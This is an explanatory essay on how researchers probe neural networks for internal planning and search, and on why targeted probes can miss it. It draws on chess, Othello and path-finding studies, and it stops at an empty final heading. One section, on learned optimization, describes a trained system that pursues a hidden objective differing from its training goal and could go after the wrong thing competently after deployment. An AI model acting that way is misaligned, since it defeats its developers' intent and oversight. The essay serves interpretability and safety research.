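# The streetlight problem in probing neural networks for planning and search

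## What it means to look for a plan inside a neural network

Researchers who study planning in neural networks want to know whether a trained network works out later steps before it takes the first one. A chess network that sacrifices a piece, or a language model that ends a line of verse on a rhyme, behaves as though it had. Researchers can't tell from behaviour alone whether it did. They can't tell from the source code either, because nobody programs the steps the network carries out. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good. So researchers examine the network's internal activity, often by choosing something a plan should contain, such as the next rhyme word or the next box to push in a puzzle, and testing whether they can read it from that activity. The streetlight problem is that this method can find planning only in the places and form that the researcher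 thought of beforehand.

### Activations and the residual stream

Given the prompt "The capital of Texas is", a language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This example assumes five tokens, one per word. Most current language models are transformers, which give each token its own position and pass all the positions through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model has a list of numbers for each position, often thousands long. These numbers are the model's activations at that layer and position.

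A transformer layer adds to the list it receives and does not overwrite it, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has added its part. Attention moves information between positions. The MLP, a small network within the layer, transforms each position separately. In the example, the stream at "is" begins as little more than a code for that word. Attention can bring in something from "capital" and "Texas", an MLP can add the fact that links them, and after the last layer a final matrix turns the stream at "is" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, with "Austin" on top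 if all goes well. Anyone with access to the model can stop this process at any layer and position and inspect what has accumulated. One could check, for instance, whether "Austin" is already present at the position of "Texas", a word before the model needs it.

Other networks have other layouts. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that plays a box-pushing puzzle on a ten-by-ten grid. In this network, the positions are squares of the board, and each square has 192 activations spread over three layers.

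### Reading a variable with a linear probe

A probe is a second, much simpler model that predicts a chosen label from activations. The usual version is linear, in the form that Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, set out:

$$f(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $W$ is a matrix with one row for each possible label, and $b$ is a list of offsets. The sum $Wh + b$ gives one score per label, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. To train the probe, a researcher runs the network on many inputs, records $h$ for each, and pairs it with the correct label. The researcher then adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct label falls. The network's weights do not change. Finally, the researcher scores the probe on inputs that were not used for training.

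Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. They describe inserting a probe as a way of asking whether there is "any information about factor ____" in that part of the model. The researcher has to choose the factor, and most of the difficulties with probing for plans start with that choice.

A probe's accuracy also needs careful interpretation. No layer can hold more information about the input than the layer before it, yet when Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured. The error fell because the answer had become easier for a linear rule to extract. A good score need not reflect anything the network learned. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the random features of an untrained network were enough to cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. Barez and colleagues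 therefore recommend a control task, training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy from that of the real one. They also warn that a low score doesn't show the information is absent, since the probe may be too weak to extract it.

### Showing that the network uses what the probe reads

Even a well-controlled reading doesn't show that the rest of the network uses the information. The information may be left over from earlier processing, or the probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with it. *Searching for Search*, an essay from the research company Conjecture, gives the example of a probe that seems to read "king safety" from the chess program AlphaZero but could be picking up the number of pieces on the board, which correlates with king safety in most games. It is especially easy for a probe to predict future outputs without detecting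 a plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the coming numbers, even though the task doesn't require a plan.

To find out what the network uses, researchers change the activations and watch the output. In activation patching they replace an activation with one from another run. Suppose the second prompt is "The capital of France is". The researcher copies the activation at "France", from some middle layer, into the same layer at "Texas" in the first run, and lets the computation continue. If the answer changes from "Austin" to "Paris", the later layers were relying on what that activation carried. The size of the effect is

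$$s = M(\text{original run}) - M(\text{patched run})$$

where $M$ is a number taken from the output, such as the score of "Austin" minus the score of "Paris".

In steering, the researcher adds a vector $v$ to the activation, giving $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. This requires no second run during the test. The vector can be a row of a probe's $W$, or the difference between the average activations in two sets of examples, such as refusals and compliant answers. If pushing along a probe's direction changes behaviour as the label predicts, the probe has found something the network responds to.

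Probes often detect information that has little effect on what the network does. In the Sokoban network, a probe for the direction in which the player would leave each square reached an F1 score of 72 out of 100 (a measure that counts both false alarms and misses). But when Taufeeque and colleagues edited the activations to change the probe's reading, the player's move changed to match in only about 7% of cases. *Where's the Plan? (2026)*, a study of language models, uses "planning-compatible representations" for what a probe can detect and "causally active planning site" for a place where patching has an effect.

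Interventions can also mislead. A steering vector can disturb several things at once, or produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism that the network does not normally use. Barez and colleagues point out that when removing some information has no effect, the network may still have been using it and have had a second copy elsewhere.

### Plans, search and heuristics

The word "planning" covers at least two things, representing a plan and searching for one. Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network *causally represents* a plan if a simple model, such as a linear probe, can extract the actions from the network's current state with reasonable accuracy, and if modifying that state changes the actions to match. Search is a process that generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes, and selects the one with the highest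 value.

A network could represent a plan without searching for one. It might recall a stock sequence of moves, or keep a single draft and improve it, without comparing alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues lean towards a similar view of their own network, with low confidence. The reverse is harder to picture but also possible. A network could search over fragments of plans, which a probe for whole sequences of moves might miss.

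In language models the future actions are words, and researchers have had to decide what effects a represented word must have before it counts as planned. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* distinguishes forward planning from backward planning. In the earlier Texas prompt, a model plans forward if it represents "Austin" at the position of "Texas" and removing that representation stops it from producing "Austin" later. It plans backward only if the representation also causes it to write the "is" that leads up to "Austin". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which all planning must influence the intermediate words. This is closer to the everyday sense of the word, in which a plan affects what one does on the way to carrying it out.

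The alternative to both planning and search is a set of heuristics, rules that go directly from the current situation to an action. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) illustrates the idea with the knight fork, a move that attacks two pieces at once. Because forks are often good, a network could learn to play them from their geometry on the current board, without representing the capture that follows. Another network might play the same fork because it had represented the capture, and a third because it had compared the fork with two other moves and rated its result highest. Nobody could tell from the move on that board which method a network had used.

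A short program that looks ahead can replace an enormous book of memorised openings, so a training process that favours compact solutions might arrive at search. But *Searching for Search* notes that a transformer makes each prediction in a fixed number of layers, which do not share weights. It would therefore have to learn a routine for evaluating positions separately in every layer where the search needed it. The essay leaves open both whether training produces search and exactly what counts as search. Monte Carlo tree search, a method that chess and Go programs use to explore lines of play, clearly qualifies, but people disagree about natural selection.

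### Why safety researchers care

Much of the interest in internal search goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. This definition is based on a system's internal structure, not its results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it isn't an optimizer, because its human designer did the searching. Most image classifiers don't search either. A network that runs a planning algorithm does, and Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer if training produced it.

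The danger is that the objective inside the network may differ from the one its developers trained it on. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the toy example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate expertly to the wrong thing. A bundle of heuristics can also fail in a new setting, but a system that searches can find new and effective ways to pursue the wrong objective. Because the two objectives produce identical behaviour in training, anyone who wants to catch the mismatch before deployment has reason to look inside the network. Finding the search would be a first step towards identifying its objective.

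This argument assumes that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective. Hubinger and colleagues make this assumption, but they also say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. If search is not necessary, a perfect detector of search would still miss some of the systems they worry about.

### The streetlight, and two ways to look

In the usual telling, a policeman finds a drunk man looking for his keys under a streetlight and asks if he is sure he lost them here. The man says no, he lost them in the park, but this is where the light is. The earliest printed version O'Toole had found when writing *Joke* (2013), a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, ran in the *Boston Herald* on 24 May 1924. In it, a man not described as drunk gropes around Copley Square at midnight for a two-dollar bill that he dropped on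 Atlantic Avenue. Social scientists had taken up the story by 1964, when the philosopher Abraham Kaplan wrote of "the principle of the drunkard's search".

People who study neural networks have mostly used the streetlight image to criticise what researchers choose to study. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, takes the phrase "streetlight interpretability" from Stephen Casper and applies it to results from toy models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) applies it to tasks that researchers picked because they were simple to define and analyse.

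A researcher using probes looks only for variables they can name and label, at the layers and positions they select, and in a form that a linear rule can read. If the network plans or searches elsewhere or in another form, the researcher will find nothing, or will find part of the process and mistake it for the whole.

The Universe of Disco's blog post *Looking under the lamppost* (2023) points out that the man in the joke is a fool only because he knows he lost his property somewhere else. Someone who has no idea where they lost it is right to start under the lamp, as long as they are willing to search the dark alley afterwards. Nobody knows in advance where a network would store a plan, so probing for an obvious variable is a reasonable way to start.

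A probe for the next rhyme is a targeted test, in which the researcher decides beforehand which variable to look for, in what form and where. Moving beyond such tests requires open-ended discovery, in which the researcher first breaks the network's activity into parts, or obtains descriptions of it, without choosing a label, and only then tries to work out what the parts do. Sparse autoencoders are the best-known tool for this. Sharkey and colleagues describe the difference as finding components for given roles versus finding the roles of given components. They argue for the second approach partly because networks solve problems in ways people would not guess. A small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, used Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, whereas a person would add and carry. Researchers understood this only in retrospect, and a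 probe for the carried digit would have been a sensible test for a method the network didn't use. A part found through open-ended work still needs an interpretation, which the researcher has to test by changing the part and seeing whether the network's behaviour changes as predicted.

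## Why a test for one plan variable can miss search

The claim that a network searches is too vague to test. A researcher studying a chess network has to replace it with a measurable claim, such as that a linear probe can read the network's second-choice move from layer ten. *Searching for Search* points out that the experiment then tests only the narrower claim, and that either result can mislead. If the probe fails, the network may still be searching in a way the probe can't detect. If it succeeds, it may have found only a correlate of that move, or information the network doesn't use.

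### The choices behind every probe

Anyone who trains a probe for a plan chooses a variable, its format, its location in the network and the inputs to run. A mistake in any of these choices can make the probe miss a search. The clearest examples come from small transformers that solve path-finding puzzles, because researchers have worked out in some detail how these networks find their paths.

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer on trees with 16 nodes. The prompt lists the tree's edges and names a goal and the root, and the network writes out the path from root to goal. It got the whole path right on 99.7% of unseen trees. The network mostly finds the path by working backwards from the goal. It copies the goal into the last position of the prompt, and each later layer adds the node one level further up.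 The first layer only does preparatory work, so the network can climb at most five levels this way.

For longer paths, the network runs the same climb from several other nodes at once. It stores the resulting pieces of path at positions whose own tokens are no use for the task, such as the commas in the prompt, and joins the pieces at the last position. Brinkmann and colleagues call these storage positions register tokens. A linear probe recovered the stored pieces from them with an F1 score of 93 out of 100. The researchers knew to look there because they had already studied where the network's attention went, whereas someone choosing positions by what the tokens mean would have skipped the commas.

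The choice of inputs also mattered. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the activations at the register tokens with ones from another tree, the network's predictions did not change on paths of up to four steps, barely changed at five steps, and changed a good deal on longer paths. An experiment on short paths alone would have wrongly suggested that the register tokens do nothing.

Probing the same network could also have given a misleading positive result. When climbing isn't enough, the network falls back on a heuristic that favours children of the current node that are not dead ends. A probe for the current node's children scores 98 by the last layer. A researcher who expected search to start from a list of possible next moves would have found that list and could easily have mistaken the fallback for the main method.

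### Search that never represents a candidate solution

Most probes for plans look for solutions or pieces of solutions, such as a sequence of moves or a word that could end the line. *Searching for Search* argues that people facing a large problem often search over something else. A chess player may look for threats. Any plan that works has to deal with the threat, so finding the threat rules out a huge number of move sequences without the player considering any of them. Before choosing a destination, a traveller can work out that a distant trip will involve booking a flight. A search may also solve smaller or simplified versions of the problem and never refer to the full one.

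The essay measures this narrowing in bits, so picking one solution out of $2^N$ takes $N$ bits. Suppose there are 1,024 possible plans. A network could list them, score them and keep the best. It could also find ten constraints, each of which eliminates half of the remaining plans. Since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, this also leaves one plan, but the network has represented ten constraints and none of the rejected plans, so a probe for rejected plans would find nothing.

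Even a researcher who guessed the right kind of object might be unable to label it. Strong chess players remember common groups of pieces as single units, and a network may compress its options into units that no person has named. The essay adds that more compressed representations are harder to tell from noise.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes a network that finds paths without listing any. Its input is a set of one-way links with no loops, plus a start and a goal, and it is trained to output the next point on a path to the goal. The researchers designed the training examples to prevent shortcuts from working, and the trained network solved nearly all the test cases. They then used attention patterns and activation patching to reconstruct its computation, with a method that does not require knowing the algorithm in advance.

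They found that the network stores, for each point, the set of points reachable from it within some number of steps. Take a chain of links from A to B to C to D to E. After one layer, each position can hold its own point and the next one, so A's set is {A, B} and B's is {B, C}. In the next layer, A's position adds B's set and becomes {A, B, C}, while C's becomes {C, D, E}. Merging A's set with C's then gives {A, B, C, D, E}. A's reach has grown from one step to two to four, and in principle it can double at every layer. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves a related result for transformers that search depth-first, following one branch until it fails and then backing up. In this case, each layer beyond the second doubles how far ahead the network can check what is reachable before it moves.

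This process contains no candidate paths. A researcher who trained probes for the best and second-best routes might find the best route near the output, where the network is about to use it, but would have no reason to expect the second-best route anywhere.

### How much a result should change one's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to put numbers on this. Let $p$ be the probability, before the test, that the network searches. Let $c$ be the test's coverage, the probability of a positive result if the network does search, averaged over the ways it might do so. Let $f$ be the false-positive rate, the probability of a positive result if it doesn't. Then

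$$P(\text{search} \mid \text{null}) = \frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

$$P(\text{search} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{pc}{pc + (1-p)f}$$

Starting from even odds, $p = 0.5$, three tests would have these effects:

| Coverage | False-positive rate | Belief in search after a null | Belief in search after a positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

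With coverage of 0.2, a null result leaves the probability that the network searches at $0.8 / (0.8 + 0.95)$, or about 0.46, barely below the prior of 0.5. A null result from a test with coverage of 0.9 would be strong evidence against search. In the last row, the test comes out positive equally often whether or not the network searches, so neither result helps determine whether it does.

Coverage can be low even when the probe is good. Suppose a network that searches has a 25% chance of storing its candidates in the form and place the researcher has chosen, and the probe finds them 80% of the time when it does. If the probe never succeeds in the other cases, coverage is $0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.2$. More training data might raise the 80% to 100%, but coverage would rise only to 0.25, and a null result would still leave the probability of search at 0.44.

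Running more tests helps if they fail for different reasons. If ten independent tests, each with coverage of 0.2 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, all returned nulls, belief that the network searches would fall from 0.5 to about 0.15. But ten linear probes on ten layers are not independent, because all ten will fail if the network stores its candidates in a form that no linear rule can read. In that case, the tenth null adds almost nothing to the first.

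Trying many probes also makes a positive result weaker evidence of search. If the ten tests are independent, a network that doesn't search has a 40% chance of producing at least one positive. If the researcher knows only that at least one of the ten was positive, belief in search rises to 0.69, compared with 0.80 after a positive from a single planned test.

These figures are invented for illustration. A researcher can measure how well a probe finds a variable that is present. The one chance in four is much harder to estimate, because it depends on all the ways a network might search, including ways nobody has thought of.

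### A bit that no linear probe can read

Researchers use linear probes so routinely that it is easy to forget they are choosing a format. Suppose a network stores one bit of a plan, $y$, in two units, $a$ and $b$, each of which is either 0 or 1. The bit is 1 when exactly one of the units is on. This is the XOR function, short for "exclusive or":

| $a$ | $b$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
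| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Together the two units determine $y$ completely. Now train a logistic regression, the two-label version of a linear probe, on equal numbers of all four cases. It predicts

$$q = \sigma(w_1 a + w_2 b + k)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training reaches its best setting when the errors $q - y$ add up to zero in three groups: all the cases, the cases with $a = 1$, and the cases with $b = 1$. If $w_1$, $w_2$ and $k$ are all zero, the prediction is 0.5 every time, and the errors from the top row to the bottom are $+0.5$, $-0.5$, $-0.5$ and $+0.5$. They cancel in all three groups. Because the cross-entropy penalty for logistic regression is convex, meaning that it has a single valley, and these four cases fix the bottom of the valley at one point, no other setting does as well. The probe will answer 0.5 on every case however much data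 it gets.

A probe with a hidden layer can solve the problem, since $y = a + b - 2ab$ and a hidden layer can compute the product. A linear probe can also solve it if the researcher first splits the data by $b$, because $y$ equals $a$ when $b$ is 0 and $1 - a$ when $b$ is 1. The simplest fix is to train the probe to predict $a$ instead of $y$. Whether a network's representation is linear therefore depends on which variable the probe is trained to predict.

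### Black and white, mine and yours

Researchers ran into this problem with a network that plays Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict a legal next move, using 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input was the list of squares played. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

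To test whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. The best linear probe had an error rate of 20.4%. Always guessing "empty" would give 47%, and a linear probe on an untrained copy of the network had an error rate of 26.7%, so training seemed to have added little. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate as low as 1.7% on the trained network, compared with 25.4% on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, the representation did not have a simple linear form.

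In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each square relative to the current player, as "mine", "yours" or "empty", because the network predicts moves for both sides. A linear probe then reached 99.6% accuracy. In their own runs, linear probes for black and white never did better than 75%.

The black-and-white labels had created an XOR. Let $a$ be 1 if a disc is "mine" and $b$ be 1 if it is White's turn. A disc is black if it is mine on Black's turn or yours on White's turn, so it is black when exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1. The linear probes still beat a constant guess, presumably because they could tell empty squares from occupied ones, which doesn't depend on whose turn it is.

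Nanda and colleagues also confirmed that the network uses the directions their probe found. They added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream to flip a disc, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.10 errors, against 2.72 when they left the activations alone. Li and colleagues' more elaborate method, which edits the board by working backwards through their non-linear probe, averaged 0.12. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on the game and reported that all of them learned the board layout, with similar features.

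Probing results for Othello-GPT also depended on the choice of inputs. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game onwards, they could often read the legal moves from an earlier layer than the complete board. A simpler rule may be enough when few squares are left. Someone who studied only late positions might have concluded that the network didn't use the board, but flipping discs in its internal representation of the board still changed its predictions as expected in those positions.

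These results concern the current state of the board, not planning. Othello-GPT was trained on random moves, so planning would not have helped it predict them. But its moves were legal 99.99% of the time, which is hard to explain unless it tracked the board, so Li and colleagues had good reason to think their first probe had missed something and to try a stronger one. Researchers looking for a plan rarely have such strong evidence. If a probe for a plan fails on a network that plays good chess, the network might really be using heuristics.

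### Too narrow or too broad

An alternative is to test for search in any form, and Hudson (2024), in *Searching for Searching for Search*, tried to write a definition that would allow this. Hudson defines search as any process that starts from sets of options (actions, outcomes or points in between), repeatedly turns them into new sets, and ends by choosing one action. This covers random guessing followed by pruning, gradient descent, which keeps a single option and improves it, and binary search, which starts with every option and discards half at each step. Hudson calls the definition useless because it is too broad to show what to look for inside a network. A narrower definition would bring back the original problem of missing whatever the network really does.

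*Spectral Journey* (Cohen, Gromov and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as search. It studies a two-layer transformer that finds shortest paths in graphs of up to ten nodes and is right 99.42% of the time. The first layer gives every edge a position in an abstract space, where edges that are close in the graph are roughly close too. The second layer attends to the edges at the current node and the edges at the target. Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that explicitly follows this method, stepping each time to whichever edge is nearest the target in that space, and it scored 99.32%. They found no sign that the transformer uses the textbook methods, which build up distances step by step.

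The network appears to compare the available edges and pick the best, which resembles a small search, but it doesn't look ahead along any route. Researchers could agree on every detail of the mechanism and still disagree about whether to call it search. The network that merges reachable sets raises a similar question because it never scores one route against another.

Hudson suggests looking for the substeps of search instead, and lists ten: generating options, eliminating them, evaluating them with scores, comparing them without scores, modifying them, merging several into fewer, splitting them into more, rearranging them, selecting among them, and "thinking", which means keeping the same options while changing how one considers the input. Each is easier to define than search as a whole, and finding one would give researchers a starting point for finding the others. Hudson admits that the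 descriptions overlap. For instance, merging two options is the same as modifying one and eliminating the other.

Finding a substep such as evaluation does not always seem to be strong evidence of search, though Hudson expects it would be. An image classifier scores every label and picks the one with the highest score, but few people would say it searches. A test for one common substep would have higher coverage than a test for a full list of plans, but also a higher false-positive rate.

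Staying general is also hard once an experiment begins. In a comment on *Searching for Searching for Search*, a reader proposed checking whether chess networks generate moves and then prune them. The experiment would train linear probes for future board positions and test whether bad continuations are easier to find in earlier layers. This is sensible, but it again commits the researcher to one variable, one format and an expected location.

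### Observing first and explaining later

*Searching for Search* proposes that researchers who don't know the right questions build tools that measure many things at once, because an experiment that returns a single yes or no is a slow way to learn. It calls this a "firehose" of evidence and compares the tools to the microscope, which let biologists see things nobody had known to ask about.

Some evidence suggests that people can miss an obvious pattern in data when they are testing specific hypotheses. Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, gave students an invented dataset listing the body mass index and daily step count of 1,786 people. A plot of one measurement against the other showed a gorilla. Some students had three specific hypotheses to test, and others were asked only what they concluded from the data. The students without hypotheses were almost five times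 as likely to notice the gorilla.

*The data-hypothesis relationship* (2021), a critical reply, objects that spotting an irrelevant gorilla is nothing like making a scientific discovery. A meteorologist who overlooks a gorilla-shaped cloud hasn't missed anything about the weather. The objection is fair if the experiment is used as evidence about discovery in general. Still, the students with hypotheses apparently drew their conclusions without plotting the data or without noticing what the plot showed, and that would matter in a real study.

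Free observation can also mislead, because people readily find stories in what they see. Yanai and Lercher themselves say in *The data-hypothesis conversation* that exploration "leads to many false ideas and blind alleys". In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied popular methods of analysing brain data to a classic computer chip that engineers understand completely. The methods revealed interesting patterns but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information. Researchers studying a brain or a neural network would have had no circuit diagram to check those results against.

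Researchers still have to test any variable they find this way, but it comes from the network's activity and not only from their own idea of a plan. Nanda's work on the Othello network began with neurons that responded on alternate moves, which suggested the labels "mine" and "yours". With those labels, an ordinary linear probe was enough.

### What a null result should include

A null result is much easier to interpret if the researcher also runs a positive control, applying the same test to a network known to contain what the test is meant to find. Sharkey and colleagues describe making such networks by compiling a simple program into a transformer's weights or by training a network in a way that forces it to follow a chosen algorithm. The transformer that merges reachable sets could also serve as a control. If a probe for candidate paths finds nothing in that transformer, a null result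 from a chess network is weak evidence that the chess network doesn't search.

Passing one control shows only that the probe can find one kind of search. To learn what other kinds it can find, researchers would need to test it on several networks that search in different ways, including some that search over constraints and some that store their options in an XOR-like code. Ideally, the people running the test wouldn't know which networks were which. *Searching for Search* mentions a similar approach called auditing games, in which one team builds a network with a hidden property and another team has to find it.

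The false-positive rate needs its own controls. Li and colleagues compared Othello-GPT with an untrained copy. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* made the same kind of comparison and found its set-merging algorithm in the trained networks but not in the untrained one. An untrained network is an easy comparison, though, because it can't do the task. A network that performs well using heuristics would be a harder test of whether the method detects search or merely competence.

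A write-up of a negative result should give the variable, the format, the layers and positions, and the inputs, along with the results of the controls and the number of other probes the researcher tried. The researcher could then replace "We found no search" with a claim such as "linear probes at the final position of layers 1 to 12 could not read the second-choice move in 5,000 middlegame positions, although the same probes could read it in a network built to store it there." Taufeeque and colleagues could not read a value estimate from their Sokoban network. This is evidence against a value stored in the form they probed for, but much weaker evidence against the network comparing plans in some other way.

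## Chess: targeted tests for look-ahead

Programmers know how to write a chess engine that looks ahead, so researchers have a fair idea of what to look for inside a network that plays well. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Erik Jenner, Shreyas Kapur and colleagues, tests for look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero (Leela). Leela normally chooses its moves with the help of Monte Carlo tree search, which runs outside the network. The team studied the network without the tree search, so it picked each move in a single pass through its layers. A bot that played this way, using a slightly smaller version of the network, reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far better than most amateurs.

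Jenner told Filan in the interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* that the ideal result would have been a clear search tree, but that "we had to settle for something much broader". The team instead found evidence that the network represents moves it is likely to make soon and uses them to choose its current move. Jenner calls this look-ahead, and reserves "search" for comparing several lines of play.

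The team's first idea was to probe for future board positions. In the online post accompanying *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner says it was hard to choose the label. Leela might represent the most likely future board, the probability of every plausible one, or a separate board for each move it could make now. As with the Othello board, a linear probe might work with one of these labels and fail with another.

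### A future move marked on its square

Leela is a transformer with 15 layers and 64 positions, one for each square of the board. It scores each possible move from the final activations at two squares, the source square that the piece leaves and the target square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network similarly stores information about future moves on the squares involved. Their main experiments all build on this guess.

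In this research, a "move" is one turn by one player. In the paper's running example, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate. So the first move's target square is g6 and the third move's is h4. If Leela chooses the knight move because of the checkmate that follows, the activations at h4 should affect that choice, even though no piece lands there until the third move.

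The team started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles in which only one move wins, and kept about 22,500. They dropped any puzzle in which a much weaker network (390,000 parameters, compared with Leela's 109 million) gave any of the solver's correct moves more than 10% probability. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50%, and the weak network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%. They set the requirement on the reply because if the opponent had two good replies, there would be no single third move to look for.

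These filters affect what the experiments can show. The paper says the team chose the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not tune them on the results. But Jenner writes in his post that the team adopted the weak network as a filter after early experiments gave noisy results, and that it made the results "instantly cleaner". The filters also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece that just moved there. Nearly all the effects are weaker in the other 17%.

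### Patching, attention heads and a probe

For activation patching, the team needed a second position for each puzzle. Using a random position made many parts of the network look important. They instead made a small change to the original board, such as adding a pawn or shifting a piece, and kept changes that ruined the winning move in Leela's assessment but barely affected the weak network's. They then copied the activations of one square at one layer from the altered position into the original run, and measured the drop in the log odds of the correct move:

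$$\log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the probability that Leela gives to that move.

At layer 10, patching the third move's target square reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average. A move that started at 50% would fall to 13%. The altered square and the first move's target also had large effects, as expected from the architecture. Among the other 61 squares, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55. It is hard to explain why h4 would matter so much more than those 61 squares unless the network is using information about the rook's later arrival there.

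The team next traced how this information reaches the first move. Each attention head has a table of 4,096 weights that set how much information each square takes from every other square. One head, L12H12, stood out when the team patched heads one at a time. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest weight was the one that carries information from the third move's target to the first move's target. Setting that weight to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

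The team also found heads whose attention follows the legal moves of one kind of piece. Of the network's 360 heads, 22 do this for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move is a rook move, rook heads might compute what the rook would attack from its new square. To test this, the team blocked information flowing out of the third move's target square in the heads for the piece making that move, except to the square the piece would come from. This reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the same links in heads for other pieces had little effect.

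Finally, they trained a probe to name the third move's target square. They modelled it on the way L12H12 compares two squares:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\left(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

Here $t_1$ and $t_3$ are the target squares of the first and third moves, $h_y$ is the activation at square $y$, and training sets the matrices $U$ and $V$ and the offset $c$. The probe scores each of the 64 squares by how well its activation fits with the activation at $t_1$, and picks the square with the highest score. Using activations after layer 12, it picked $t_3$ correctly 92% of the time. The same probe on a randomly initialised copy of Leela was right 15% of the time.

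The interventions disrupt Leela's choice of move but don't steer it toward a particular alternative, so they don't meet Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of a causally represented plan. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often hurt Leela's play, but so did other changes of similar size. The team had no result in which adding a vector made Leela prefer a different move. Jenner also said that some puzzles showed no effect, even after the filtering. The experiments are good evidence that Leela often uses information about one later move in this kind of position, but they don't show how it does so.

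### Longer lines

Testing only the third move's target square can't show how far ahead the network looks. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the same methods to the solver's next two moves, the fifth and seventh. Patching the fifth move's target square had a noticeable effect in most groups of puzzles. The evidence for the seventh move is weak, although the paper's abstract describes processing "up to seven moves ahead". Patching the seventh move's target square had a small effect, and a probe for that move did only slightly better than the same probe on a random network.

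Cruz also sorted the puzzles by which moves share a target square, and found that the results depended heavily on the pattern. In three-move puzzles, the third move's square mattered most when the opponent's reply landed on the first move's square, as in a sacrifice. It mattered less when all three moves went to different squares, and least when the third move recaptured on the square of the reply. The ordering was roughly the same for moves three, four and five. L12H12 was important for the sacrifices and less so elsewhere, and it mattered more when the line ended in checkmate. Another head, L12H17, mattered more in longer lines without checkmate, so studying only L12H12 would have explained just one family of tactics.

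Jenner and colleagues found no special role for the square of the opponent's reply, and suggested that the reply may be too obvious in their dataset. Cruz could read the opponent's moves from the activations with high accuracy, but patching their squares still had no clear direct effect. A chess engine has to consider the opponent's best answer, so a method that doesn't reveal how the network uses that answer misses a central part of any search. Keeping only positions with one obvious reply makes this part especially hard to detect.

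### Rival moves

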